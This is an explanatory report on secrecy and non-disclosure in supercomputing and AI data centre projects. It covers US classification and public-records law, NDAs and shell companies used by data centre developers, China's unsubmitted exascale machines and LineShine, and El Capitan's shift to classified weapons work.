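# Secrecy and non-disclosure agreements in national supercomputing and AI development

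## What is kept secret about large computing projects, and by what means

A supercomputer is a machine with thousands of processors working together on one problem. Governments have long paid for the largest ones, to simulate nuclear weapons, break codes, forecast the weather and do science. Companies have now overtaken governments, with data centres full of AI chips for training and running AI models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a public dataset of some 500 AI systems and found that companies' share of its total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The largest machine they knew of in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts of electricity, as much as 250,000 households.

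Public and private owners of large computers both withhold a good deal about them. Government agencies can usually rely on a law that permits this, while companies more often rely on contracts or simply publish nothing. As ownership of the biggest machines has shifted to the private sector, state secrecy rules have become less important to the field as a whole and commercial confidentiality has become more important.

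### The facts at issue

An outsider, meaning anyone without privileged access (a researcher, a journalist, a neighbour of the site, often a legislator), would want to know the following about a project:

- whether it exists at all
- where it is
- how much power it can draw, and which chips it contains and how many
- who owns it, which may not be the name on the land deed
- who uses it, since an owner can rent out capacity to customers anywhere in the world
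- what they use it for, such as training a new AI model, serving an existing one or simulating a warhead
- what the resulting AI system can do

A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide because it needs land, power lines and a large construction crew. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Stacie McDonald, who advises data centre developers on public relations, telling a trade conference that such a project is the "worst kept secret ever" because the workers tell the whole town. Once the building is finished, it is much harder to see who uses it and for what. Pilz and colleagues tried to identify the machine used for each of the 25 largest known AI training runs. They found a plausible candidate for about half and official confirmation for only a third.

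### Means of secrecy and who can lift them

Classification is the most formal means of secrecy. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for it in the United States. An official with classifying authority may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The information must also fall under one of eight subjects, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The subjects include cryptology, scientific and technological matters that relate to national security, and the capabilities of systems and installations, so information about a computer built for an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory easily qualifies. Information about a data centre that a company builds for its own customers qualifies only if the government has some claim on that information,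 however sensitive the work inside.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, to spare an agency embarrassment or to restrain competition. They must set a date for the classification to end, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with longer periods for a few subjects such as cryptologic systems and the design of weapons of mass destruction. The official who classified the information can declassify it, as can that official's successor or superior. A leak does not declassify information, so an agency may decline to discuss something that newspapers have already printed.

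Outsiders have two narrow routes to classified records. They can ask the agency to review a document for declassification, if they describe it well enough for staff to find it, or they can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law. *Exemption 1*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, sets out the clause that lets agencies withhold records that are "in fact properly classified". A requester can therefore argue in court that a record was not properly classified. But if the existence of a record is itself classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one.

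Classification has recently extended to the government's testing of privately owned AI models. In June 2026, President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. It also provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, subject to "nondisclosure requirements".

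A statute can also protect the confidentiality of what firms tell a regulator. Congress often promises secrecy so that firms will be candid, as it did for export licence applications, and a separate exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold the information. The information may be purely commercial, and no one has to show that releasing it would damage national security. Congress can lift the restriction by changing the statute, and some statutes let a senior official release information in the national interest.

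Where no such statute applies, a firm can turn to the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which exists in federal law and, in varying forms, in state laws. When someone requests information such as a data centre's expected electricity demand, the agency usually asks the firm whether it objects, the firm marks the passages it regards as secret, and the agency decides what to black out. The firm can drop its objection at any time, and a judge can overrule it. The US Supreme Court made the federal exemption easier to use in 2019, when it held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The firm need not prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm.

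A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) binds only those who sign it, whereas an agency can cite a statutory exemption against anyone who requests a record. If one signatory breaks an NDA, the other can sue for damages or ask a court to enforce silence. Five city leaders in Farmington, Minnesota, signed an NDA with the developer Tract in October 2023, more than six months before residents learned of the data centre it concerned, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Farmington residents couldn't get answers about a proposed data center* (2025). Don Gemberling, a spokesman for an open-government group, told the newspaper that under Minnesota law government data is public unless a state or federal law protects it, and that an NDA "is neither a statute nor a federal law". This is an advocate's interpretation, not a court ruling, though the newspaper did obtain the NDA itself through a public records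 request.

Some other states exempt records of negotiations with businesses that are looking for a site, so an NDA adds little protection there. An NDA can also help a firm show that it received an assurance of privacy, which matters under the federal test, but the contract alone does not determine whether the records can be withheld.

NDAs conceal a good deal even where they cannot exempt a record from disclosure, because they stop officials from talking and encourage everyone to create fewer records. The mayor of Hampton, another Minnesota town, declined to sign one, but the Minnesota Star Tribune found that he promised the people behind a proposed project to keep their information confidential "so long as you don't leave any material at city hall". A records law cannot be used to obtain documents that the city never held. The party an NDA protects can release the others from it. Saxena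 reports that Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI each pledged during 2026 to stop using NDAs with local governments, though OpenAI made an exception for narrow categories of business information. The pledges do not always bind the firms' partners and contractors.

Shell companies and code names hide who owns a project, but not the project itself. A firm registers a subsidiary under a meaningless name, and the subsidiary buys the land, applies for permits and signs the NDAs. This requires no secrecy law, since many US states let a company register without naming its ultimate owners. In March 2021 a Farmington official signed an NDA with one such company, Amber Kestral LLC, over a data centre campus code-named Project Envis. The campus was never built. A company of the same name later turned out to be behind a Meta data centre in nearby Rosemount, the Minnesota Star Tribune noted. Reusing a shell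 company weakens the disguise, because once somebody has connected it to its parent in one town, its name in another town's files is a strong clue to the owner.

The simplest means is not to publish, and governments do this even with unclassified material. In August 2026 the White House decided to share its finished framework for reviewing AI models only with participating companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The framework was not classified, but an official told The Next Web that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo, officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models.

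The public can still request unclassified government records and challenge a refusal. On September 1, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records on the AI reviews (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the suit names four agencies as defendants, and the group objects that the public knows almost nothing about which companies take part, how the government selects them or what legal authority it relies on.

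Nobody can file such a request with a private company, which decides what to reveal about its own machines unless a legislature or regulator compels it to report. Pilz and colleagues searched extensively but estimate that their dataset captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage depended heavily on whether owners had a motive to disclose. The researchers located roughly a fifth to a third of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Nvidia sells to many customers who like to publicise them, but less than 4% of the AI chips that Google designs and keeps for its own data centres. Firms that do publish figures often give vague ones, such as "more than 4,000" chips.

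Outsiders also withhold information. The same researchers removed their method for finding Chinese systems from their paper, along with details that would identify those systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost content or begun to carry malware. The precaution is sensible, but it means readers cannot check that part of the dataset without asking for access.

### Reasons for secrecy, and the case for openness

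Military and intelligence agencies hide a computer's capacity and purpose because an adversary could infer from them what the agency can simulate, decrypt or detect. Another motive is fear of sanctions, which is well founded in China. Pilz and colleagues note that announcements of Chinese supercomputers around 2020 were often followed by American trade restrictions on the organisations involved. Companies usually keep secrets to protect themselves from competitors, since a rival that knows how many chips a developer has, and when they come into use, can guess at the timing and scale of the developer's next model.

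Much of the secrecy around building sites protects the developer's bargaining position. A landowner who learns that the buyer is one of the world's richest companies will ask for a higher price, and a developer who is still comparing towns prefers that none of them know which sites the others have offered. Securities law also encourages secrecy. A US company that plans to sell shares can first submit its papers to the regulator in confidence, and its lawyers will normally discourage careless talk before the sale, although the law later requires the company to publish a long prospectus. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that it had made such a confidential submission, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). Operators also cite physical security, because floor plans and the routes of power lines would help a saboteur or a thief.

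Companies have some motives for secrecy that they would not publicize. Steven Gonzalez Monserrate, who studies data centres, told the Minnesota Star Tribune that NDAs sometimes keep a community uninformed so that activists have less time to act, though he added that they do not necessarily imply bad intentions. A company that stays silent for this reason breaks no rules, whereas an official who classified a document for the same reason would.

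The case for openness is that the people who bear the consequences of these projects should know about them. Residents share their water and power supply with a data centre, and may first hear of it after officials have negotiated its tax breaks. Governments need to know what computing capacity exists on their territory to plan electricity grids or make policy on AI, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that they could require companies to report it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified test keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order does not provide for even an unclassified summary to Congress, so nobody outside can tell whether officials apply their threshold consistently. That criticism is hard to answer on security grounds, since a summary need not reveal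 the test.

### Units, precision and the TOP500

Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine does each second. The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits and an 8-bit number only one or two. Simulations of weather or explosions generally need 64-bit numbers because rounding errors build up over many steps. AI models tolerate much lower precision. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and have since been moving to 8-bit. Shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so an AI chip can process far more of them per second.

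To compare different AI chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak 8-bit speed of a single Nvidia H100, about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Analysts can also gauge a project's size by its power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Pilz and colleagues multiply a chip's power by 2.03 to allow for the rest of the server and the network, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts. One megawatt of IT power, the power that reaches the computers, is therefore enough for roughly 700 H100s. By the same arithmetic, the 200,000 chips of Colossus need 284 megawatts of IT power. Adding 10% for cooling and other overheads brings the total to about 313 megawatts, close to the published figure of 300. Estimating computing speed from megawatts is less reliable, because newer chips perform more operations per watt and outsiders may not know which chips a project uses.

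The TOP500, the best-known public source on large computers, ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by a measure that suits AI badly. It began in 1993 and appears every June and November. Owners enter voluntarily by running Linpack, a benchmark in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations at 64-bit precision. In the June 2026 edition, summarised in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), Microsoft's Eagle scored 561 petaflop/s (5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s), about a quarter more than the 442 petaflop/s of Japan's Fugaku. At 8-bit precision, according to Pilz and colleagues, Eagle reaches 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second and Fugaku 4.3 × 10^18, or about 14,500 H100-equivalents against 2,150. That gap is nearly sevenfold because Eagle contains H100s, while Fugaku has only general-purpose processors with no special circuitry for low-precision arithmetic. The 8-bit figures are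 theoretical peaks and the Linpack scores are measurements, so the gap on an actual AI task could be somewhat different.

Measured results are consistent with this. The TOP500's organisers also publish scores on HPL-MxP, a variant of Linpack that lets a machine do much of the work at lower precision. According to TOP500, China's LineShine, first on the main list with 2.2 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s), scored 3.6 times higher on HPL-MxP than on Linpack and came fourth. The American machine El Capitan, second on the main list, scored 9.2 times higher and came first, at more than twice LineShine's speed.

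Most AI machines are missing from the ranking, which is a larger problem. A Linpack run ties up expensive chips and engineers for no commercial return, and the result gives competitors information. Only 27 new systems entered the November 2026 edition, the fewest ever, despite record spending on computing hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* attributes this to AI data centres, which absorb most new hardware and never submit a score. The article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI capacity exceeds 15 million H100e. Eagle, seventh on the list, has about a thousandth of that capacity. State-owned machines can be missing too. Chinese centres stopped submitting results around 2022, and LineShine was still the only large Chinese system submitted since then as of November 2026, according to TOP500 (2026).

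## China's exascale supercomputers and the TOP500 list

For most of the 2010s, China's supercomputing centres competed openly for first place on the TOP500. Tianhe-2, designed by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), led from 2013 to 2015 with a Linpack score of 33.9 petaflop/s. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, led in 2016 and 2017 with 93 petaflop/s. Chinese engineers then built at least two exascale machines, which can do at least 10^18 FLOP/s at 64-bit precision, but did not submit them to the list. They needed no secrecy law to withhold them, because the TOP500 is voluntary. They also made little effort to hide that the machines existed, since scientists kept publishing papers about their work on them. Most of what outsiders know comes from those papers and from leaks.

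### Export restrictions and the end of submissions

Tianhe-2 relied on American parts, including Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators, which are add-on chips for heavy arithmetic. According to The Next Platform, a trade publication, the US government cut off the supply in 2015 to hold back Chinese work on nuclear weapons and aircraft design, among other things. The cutoff did not make Chinese centres more secretive. NUDT began designing its own accelerator, and a year later TaihuLight took first place with a Chinese processor.

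In 2018 developers publicly presented prototypes of three exascale machines. TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities* reported that Yang Meihong, director of the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, expected the full-size Sunway machine in late 2020 or the first half of 2021. Sugon built the third prototype. According to TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype*, the prototype may have used processors that the Chinese firm Hygon made under licence from the American chip designer AMD.

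China first showed signs of withdrawing from the TOP500 in 2019. DatacenterDynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*, citing the trade publication HPCwire, reports that Chinese centres provisionally submitted two machines that year, with scores of about 260 and 315 petaflop/s, and withdrew them before the list was published. Either would have beaten the leader, the American machine Summit, which scored 148.6. In the same year the US put THATIC, AMD's Chinese partner, on the Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this list, and the government usually refuses it. In April 2021 the US added Phytium, which designs processors for the Tianhe machines, along with Sunway's chip developers and several national supercomputing centres, including those in Wuxi and Shenzhen.

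Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting results. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* gives 2019 as the year of the last Linpack result, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says submissions stopped around 2021, and a Reuters report in The Standard, *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, says 2023. These dates probably do not all refer to the same thing. According to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, China still had 173 machines on the list in mid-2022, compared with 126 for the United States, and some Chinese universities were still sending data to ranking bodies. No Chinese machine faster than TaihuLight appeared on the list until June 2026.

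It was also unclear at first whether anyone had ordered Chinese institutions to stop submitting. A Chinese scientist who was not authorised to speak told the South China Morning Post that the country's supercomputing institutions had "indefinitely halted" their submissions because of trade frictions with the US. In the same article, Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies Chinese industry, warned against assuming that the order came from above. Later testimony favours the scientist's version. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Chinese researchers had told Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500 and introduced the Linpack benchmark, that they were not permitted to submit. His account is second-hand, but he knows the researchers and spoke on the record.

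### Leaks about OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and a third machine

In October 2021 The Next Platform published *China Has Already Reached Exascale*, based on an anonymous source. DatacenterDynamics' *China may already have two exascale supercomputers* summarises the claims. The source said OceanLight, TaihuLight's successor in Wuxi, had a theoretical peak of 1.3 exaflop/s, scored 1.05 exaflop/s on Linpack and drew 35 megawatts. Tianhe-3, NUDT's new machine, was reportedly about as fast, but the source gave no power figure for it. Both reportedly ran the benchmark in March 2021, a month before the new Entity List designations. That date at least fits the schedule Yang had announced three years earlier.

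In November, at SC21, the main American supercomputing conference, David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, repeated the figures for OceanLight and raised those for Tianhe-3 to a peak of 1.7 exaflop/s and a Linpack score of 1.3. Engineers had only finished Tianhe-3 at the end of October, which would explain the increase. Kahaner spoke publicly but was passing on other people's information ("We were just told the day before yesterday"). HPCwire reported, as DatacenterDynamics noted, that several sources had corroborated the core of the talk. Any of those sources could also have been The Next Platform's, so the reports may not be independent. All the Linpack figures for these two machines ultimately come from unidentified people.

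Kahaner also described a third machine, which Sugon was to build in Shenzhen. It was meant to reach 2 exaflop/s in 2022 with Hygon processors, but the 2019 designation had cut Hygon off from AMD's newer designs. Depei Qian of Beihang University had said Sugon would switch to a new version of the processor and a Hygon accelerator. Kahaner doubted Sugon could make the switch quickly.

Dongarra was more optimistic about the third machine after attending a workshop in Beijing in 2023, and told Ling in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* (2023) that all three machines might already be running. Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* reported that the third machine had come online, a firmer claim than Dongarra's. The interview also contradicts the leaks on one point, because Dongarra said that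 the Chinese centres "have not run the benchmarks". A year earlier, the complaint had only been that the TOP500 had not received any results, which is easier to reconcile with the other evidence.

In November 2023, *New Sunway* (Peng, 2023) cited an unnamed Chinese computer scientist as saying that China had an undisclosed supercomputer more powerful than OceanLight. The scientist did not give the machine's name, location or speed, so nobody can check the claim.

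### Working out OceanLight's size from a scientific paper

The best evidence about OceanLight comes from *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for achievements in supercomputing. Google had announced in 2019 that its quantum processor Sycamore needed 200 seconds for a sampling task that would take Summit 10,000 years. Liu and colleagues simulated the same kind of random quantum circuit on what they called the new Sunway supercomputer, which took 304 seconds for the Sycamore case. They concede in an appendix that a naive like-for-like comparison would increase this to about seven days. That weakens their case against Google but not the paper's evidence about the computer.

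They had to describe the hardware to show that they had used it well, and their figures can be multiplied out:

- **Cores.** Each processor has six groups of cores, and each group has 64 computing cores and one that manages them. That makes 6 × 65 = 390 cores. The largest run used 107,520 processors, one per node, so it used 107,520 × 390 = 41,932,800 cores.
- **Peak speed.** Two groups together can do 4.7 × 10^12 operations per second at 32-bit precision. A processor has three such pairs, which gives 14.1 × 10^12, and 107,520 processors give about 1.5 × 10^18, or 1.5 exaflop/s.
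- **Achieved speed.** The largest simulation ran at 1.2 exaflop/s, which is 80% of that peak. With a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit numbers it ran at 4.4 exaflop/s, about 75% of a peak of 5.9.
- **Memory.** Each node has 96 gigabytes, so the nodes in the run had about 10 petabytes between them.

Liu and colleagues calculated speed by counting the arithmetic operations in the program and dividing by the average time of three runs. The processor's counters gave totals 10–20% higher, but the team used the lower count. They also published part of their results so that other groups could check the answers. Those checks cannot confirm how fast the machine ran, so readers depend on the team's honesty and the prize judges for the speed.

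These speeds are for 32-bit numbers, whereas Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which many chips process at half the rate. In late 2021, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* questioned the leaked scores because a machine that managed only 1.2 exaflop/s at 32 bits seemed unlikely to have reached 1.05 at 64. A few months later, The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* addressed this objection using another paper, about an AI model called BaGuaLu. The Sunway processor has the same peak speed at both precisions, about 14 teraflop/s (14 × 10^12 FLOP/s). *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives 13.8 teraflop/s at 64 bits, which comes to 1.49 exaflop/s across 107,520 processors.

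The leaked score of 1.05 exaflop/s would be 71% of this peak, and TaihuLight scored 74% of its peak. The leaked peak of 1.3 exaflop/s is too low for the whole machine but would fit a test on about 94,000 processors, perhaps before the rest were ready. The BaGuaLu run used a similar number, 96,000. These comparisons make the leaked numbers believable but don't confirm them.

In 2023 a team from Tsinghua University and the centre that develops the Sunway machines published a result on HPL-MxP, the lower-precision variant of Linpack. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *The 40-Million-Core Sunway Supercomputer*, they reached more than 5 exaflop/s on over 40 million cores, at more than 85% of peak. The flame paper gives 55.3 teraflop/s per processor at 16-bit precision, which makes the peak for 107,520 processors 5.9 exaflop/s. At 85% of peak, they would reach 5.05 exaflop/s. The two papers'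 figures therefore agree closely, although the teams may have copied the specifications from the same source.

Much about the machine remains unknown. The largest run used 105 cabinets, which sets only a minimum for the machine's size. The Next Platform guessed that it might have 160, for a peak of almost 2.3 exaflop/s, but called this a hunch. Liu and colleagues do not mention power consumption, and no other source supports the leaked figure of 35 megawatts. A run of a few minutes also reveals little about reliability, and long simulations need all of the machine's many parts to work for hours or days. The authors' affiliations identify the institutions behind this one project but not who used the computer for the rest of the year. The location is also uncertain. *New Sunway*, a reference page by supercomputing specialist Glenn K. Lockwood, places it "maybe" in Qingdao instead of Wuxi.

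Papers are also a poor guide to the number of machines, because counting a new machine for each new node count will give too high a total. In 2023, Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores* reported a new Sunway machine with 49,230 nodes, based on another Gordon Bell entry. That works out to 390 cores per node, the same as OceanLight, so the machine had the same processor. The team could have used slightly less than half of OceanLight.

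### LineShine and the lists of 2026

LineShine, the supercomputer that ended China's silence on the TOP500 list in June 2026, belongs to the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. It ranked first by a margin of more than 20%. Shenzhen Government Online (2026) publicised the win with a photograph of the chief designer, Lu Yutong, receiving the award in Hamburg. Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the submission was more surprising than the speed, which was expected.

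Details of the machine had already appeared in scientific papers. The flame study, from August 2025, used a 256-node pilot system with the same LX2 processor. In April 2026, two months before the ranking, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* described LineShine as having 20,480 nodes with two processors each, and gave each processor's speed as up to 60.3 teraflop/s at 64-bit precision. Those figures imply a peak of 2.47 exaflop/s for the full system.

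This makes LineShine a rare test of the method used on OceanLight, because outsiders can compare the result with an official entry. TOP500 (2026) lists 13,789,440 cores and a peak of 2.74 exaflop/s. At 608 cores per node, the benchmark used 22,680 nodes, so the estimate from the paper was about 10% too low, even though the paper described 20,480 nodes as the full machine. The TOP500 entry may also be slightly low. Glenn K. Lockwood counted 184 frames of 128 nodes, or 23,552 nodes, in a network diagram that Lu presented. An error of this size would not change anyone's view of whether a machine is exascale. However, LineShine's owners were about to announce it, and one success with such a machine does not guarantee the same accuracy for the others.

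China disclosed much about LineShine but withheld the origin of its chips. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, describes the memory, network and cabinets in detail, but notes that the exact processor model, the manufacturer and the fabrication process are "not stated". Lockwood points out that some of the system's mathematical software comes from Huawei. This suggests some connection with the company but does not show who designed or made the processor.

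The older machines were still missing from TOP500's November 2026 list, but scientists routinely write about them. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of steel in nuclear reactors, gives 64-bit peaks of 1.5 exaflop/s for the new Sunway and 1.6 for Tianhe-3, close to the 1.7 that Kahaner reported. Its Tianhe-3 figures are not quite consistent. The paper lists more than 110,000 nodes and a processor of up to 11.5 teraflop/s, which gives about 1.27 exaflop/s, and a peak of 1.6 would require some 139,000 such processors. It also identifies the processor as the MT-3000, whereas Kahaner had described a Phytium chip with a Matrix 2000+ accelerator. Either the leak was wrong about the processor or the design changed.

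The April paper that described LineShine also reports using another exascale machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, for a total of 45,056, so each accelerator would need about 22 teraflop/s at 64-bit precision for the machine to reach one exaflop/s. The paper describes its main processors as "CISC-based", a term that covers x86 chips such as Hygon's AMD-derived processors. The machine could be a later form of Sugon's, but the evidence is only circumstantial, and LineShine has taken the place in Shenzhen intended for Sugon's machine.

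### Why the centres stayed silent

The usual explanation is that China feared sanctions. Dongarra speculated in 2023 that a Chinese machine in first place might provoke the US into restricting technology further. The dates only partly support this. The 2015 restriction came before TaihuLight openly took first place, so sanctions alone did not cause the silence. But restrictions were much broader by the time of the 2019 withdrawals and the decision not to submit in 2021. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* (The Next Platform, 2021) reports that a contact at a Chinese facility was already complaining in April 2021 that the world would not recognise the engineers' work. It concludes that officials had decided early, perhaps before the benchmark runs. If officials hoped silence would keep the centres off the Entity List, it did not, since the US added them that April.

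The centres avoided publicity, and with it the political pressure that a headline about Chinese supremacy might create in Washington. They were not hiding the machines' capability from American officials, who can also read scientific papers. The Next Platform described the prize papers as a "soft announce", which gave the engineers credit among their peers without a place in the ranking.

This explanation is more plausible for foreign-made chips. A centre already on the Entity List has less to lose from further American action than a supplier that still has access to foreign factories. DatacenterDynamics reported that Phytium lost its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, after it was put on the list in 2021, and Sugon depended on AMD's designs. The explanation fits OceanLight less well, because The Next Platform attributes its processor to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. But it fits LineShine's disclosures.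 The Shenzhen centre has been on the Entity List since 2021 and now advertises its machine, while nobody will name the factory that makes the chips. This would make sense if the supplier has more to lose than the centre, although no Chinese official has confirmed that reason.

Military use is a weaker explanation for keeping the machines off the list. The US government cited weapons research as a reason for its restrictions, and NUDT belongs to the armed forces, so somebody probably uses Tianhe-3 for defence work. But a state can rank a machine and still keep its work secret. The US did this with El Capitan, which it benchmarked before moving it to classified calculations. A government that wanted to hide a weapons computer would also be unlikely to let university teams enter it for international prizes. Military secrecy may be the reason for hiding machines that appear in no papers, such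 as the undisclosed one that Peng's source mentioned, but there is no evidence to examine.

The cost of running the benchmark cannot have been decisive. LineShine's Linpack run took 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours, according to Lockwood. At 42.2 megawatts, it would have used about 190 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $19,000 at an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour. Preparation takes far longer and requires skilled engineers, but the Sunway team did that work for HPL-MxP in 2023 and published the result. If the leaks are right, both centres had already run Linpack in 2021 and only needed to submit the scores.

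Rivalry over rank may have played some part. People who spoke to The Next Platform in 2021 suspected that China did not want to take first place only to lose it within months to Frontier, the American exascale machine then under construction. LineShine entered the list with a comfortable lead, which is consistent with a preference for submitting clear winners. But OceanLight would have led both 2021 lists by a wide margin, and Frontier did not appear until mid-2022.

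China's own supercomputer ranking, the Top 100, also named no exascale system during these years. The omission fits an official ban on publishing scores, which Chinese researchers also described to Dongarra, because American officials can read a Chinese ranking as easily as the TOP500. If the centres had merely lost interest in a foreign-run list, they could still have published their scores at home.

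## El Capitan and the US intelligence agencies' classified computers

The United States lists its fastest nuclear weapons computer, El Capitan, on the public TOP500 ranking, whereas China kept its first exascale machines off it. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the ranking from November 2024 to June 2026. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy branch that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The NNSA publishes the machine's price, chips and speed, but most of its scientists' calculations on it are secret.

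US intelligence agencies disclose much less. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, does not enter its computers in the ranking. Outsiders learned much of what they know about its $10 billion cloud computing contract because a losing bidder complained.

### A public tender for a weapons computer

El Capitan began with an ordinary tender. On February 1, 2018, Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced that it was preparing a joint purchase with Argonne and Livermore (notice copied on SAM Daily, 2018). The request for proposals followed in April under the name CORAL-2. Feldman (2018), in *DOE Shifts Exascale Plans into High Gear*, put the budget at up to $1.8 billion for at least two machines.

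The laboratories posted the tender documents on a public website. According to insideHPC's *DOE Issues RFP for Exascale Supercomputers* (2018), the laboratories wanted each machine to reach at least 1,300 petaflop/s, draw no more than 40 megawatts (preferably 20 to 30) and run for about six days between failures. Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reported that Livermore's machine would cost up to $600 million. The money would come from the NNSA programme that simulates warheads because the US no longer tests them underground.

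Anyone could therefore learn the machine's site, purpose, approximate speed and maximum cost more than a year before there was a contract. In August 2019 the NNSA signed a $600 million contract with the manufacturer Cray, now part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The Department of Energy's *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019) announced a speed of more than 1.5 exaflop/s and delivery in late 2022. Exchange Monitor noted that the agency did not disclose detailed terms or the number of bids it had received.

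Delivery slipped by more than a year. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that the first compute nodes arrived in March 2024 and that Livermore accepted the machine in October. It entered the TOP500 list the following month at 1.742 exaflop/s, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* (2024). TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gave a new score of 1.809 exaflop/s. Tom's Hardware reported that the machine drew 29.69 megawatts, which is within the range the laboratories had asked for in 2018.

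Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also publishes enough detail about the hardware for outsiders to check the figures against each other. Its *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, which combine a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor, and a peak of 2.79 exaflop/s, or about 63 teraflop/s per chip. The page also lists 1,069,056 processor cores at 96 per node, which makes 11,136 nodes with four chips each, but it gives a total of 11,520 nodes. The other 384 may be service nodes or later additions. The 3% discrepancy is minor, but it shows that official figures can be inconsistent even when nobody is hiding anything.

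### The move to a classified network

Livermore first ran El Capitan on a network for unclassified work. On March 13, 2025, *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025) told users that the machine would start moving to the laboratory's classified network four days later. Its file system would start empty, so users had to save their data elsewhere. Livermore had moved an earlier machine, Sequoia, in the same way in 2013 (Johnston, 2013, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*).

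Weapons calculations come under stricter rules than most classified information. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons design secret as soon as someone produces it, without an official having to classify it, and sets no date for its release.

There is little public information about how scientists have used El Capitan since the move. LeGendre and Bertsch include a chart of jobs by size, but it covers only January 1 to March 16, 2025, the day before the move began. They describe runs of three unclassified programs. One, Ares, divided a fluid-mixing problem into 97.5 billion zones and achieved four times the throughput of Livermore's previous machine, Sierra, on half as many nodes. They say only that early users are "actively running on the system" when discussing the classified work. When a company asked what percentage of the laboratory's workloads needed classified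 processing, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) answered "a majority".

Classification does not explain all of the missing information. LeGendre and Bertsch name more than a dozen benchmarks from the acceptance tests but omit the results. Several of the benchmarks are openly available programs, such as LAMMPS, which simulates molecules. The results might show how well the supplier met its contract, which would be a commercial reason to omit them, but the report does not give a reason.

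Scientists can also publish some work from a machine on a classified network. England and colleagues planned to finish entries for the Gordon Bell Prize in the weeks after the move. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, El Capitan contributed to the tsunami study that won the prize in 2025 and to a rocket exhaust simulation that was a finalist.

For other open research, Livermore has a smaller version called Tuolumne. Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance* reported that the laboratory planned for it to have 10% to 15% of El Capitan's performance, and Science Japan noted that Tuolumne ranked 12th in the world in November 2025. Published results from Tuolumne give outsiders a fair idea of how fast a given program would run on El Capitan, but they do not show which programs the weapons designers run.

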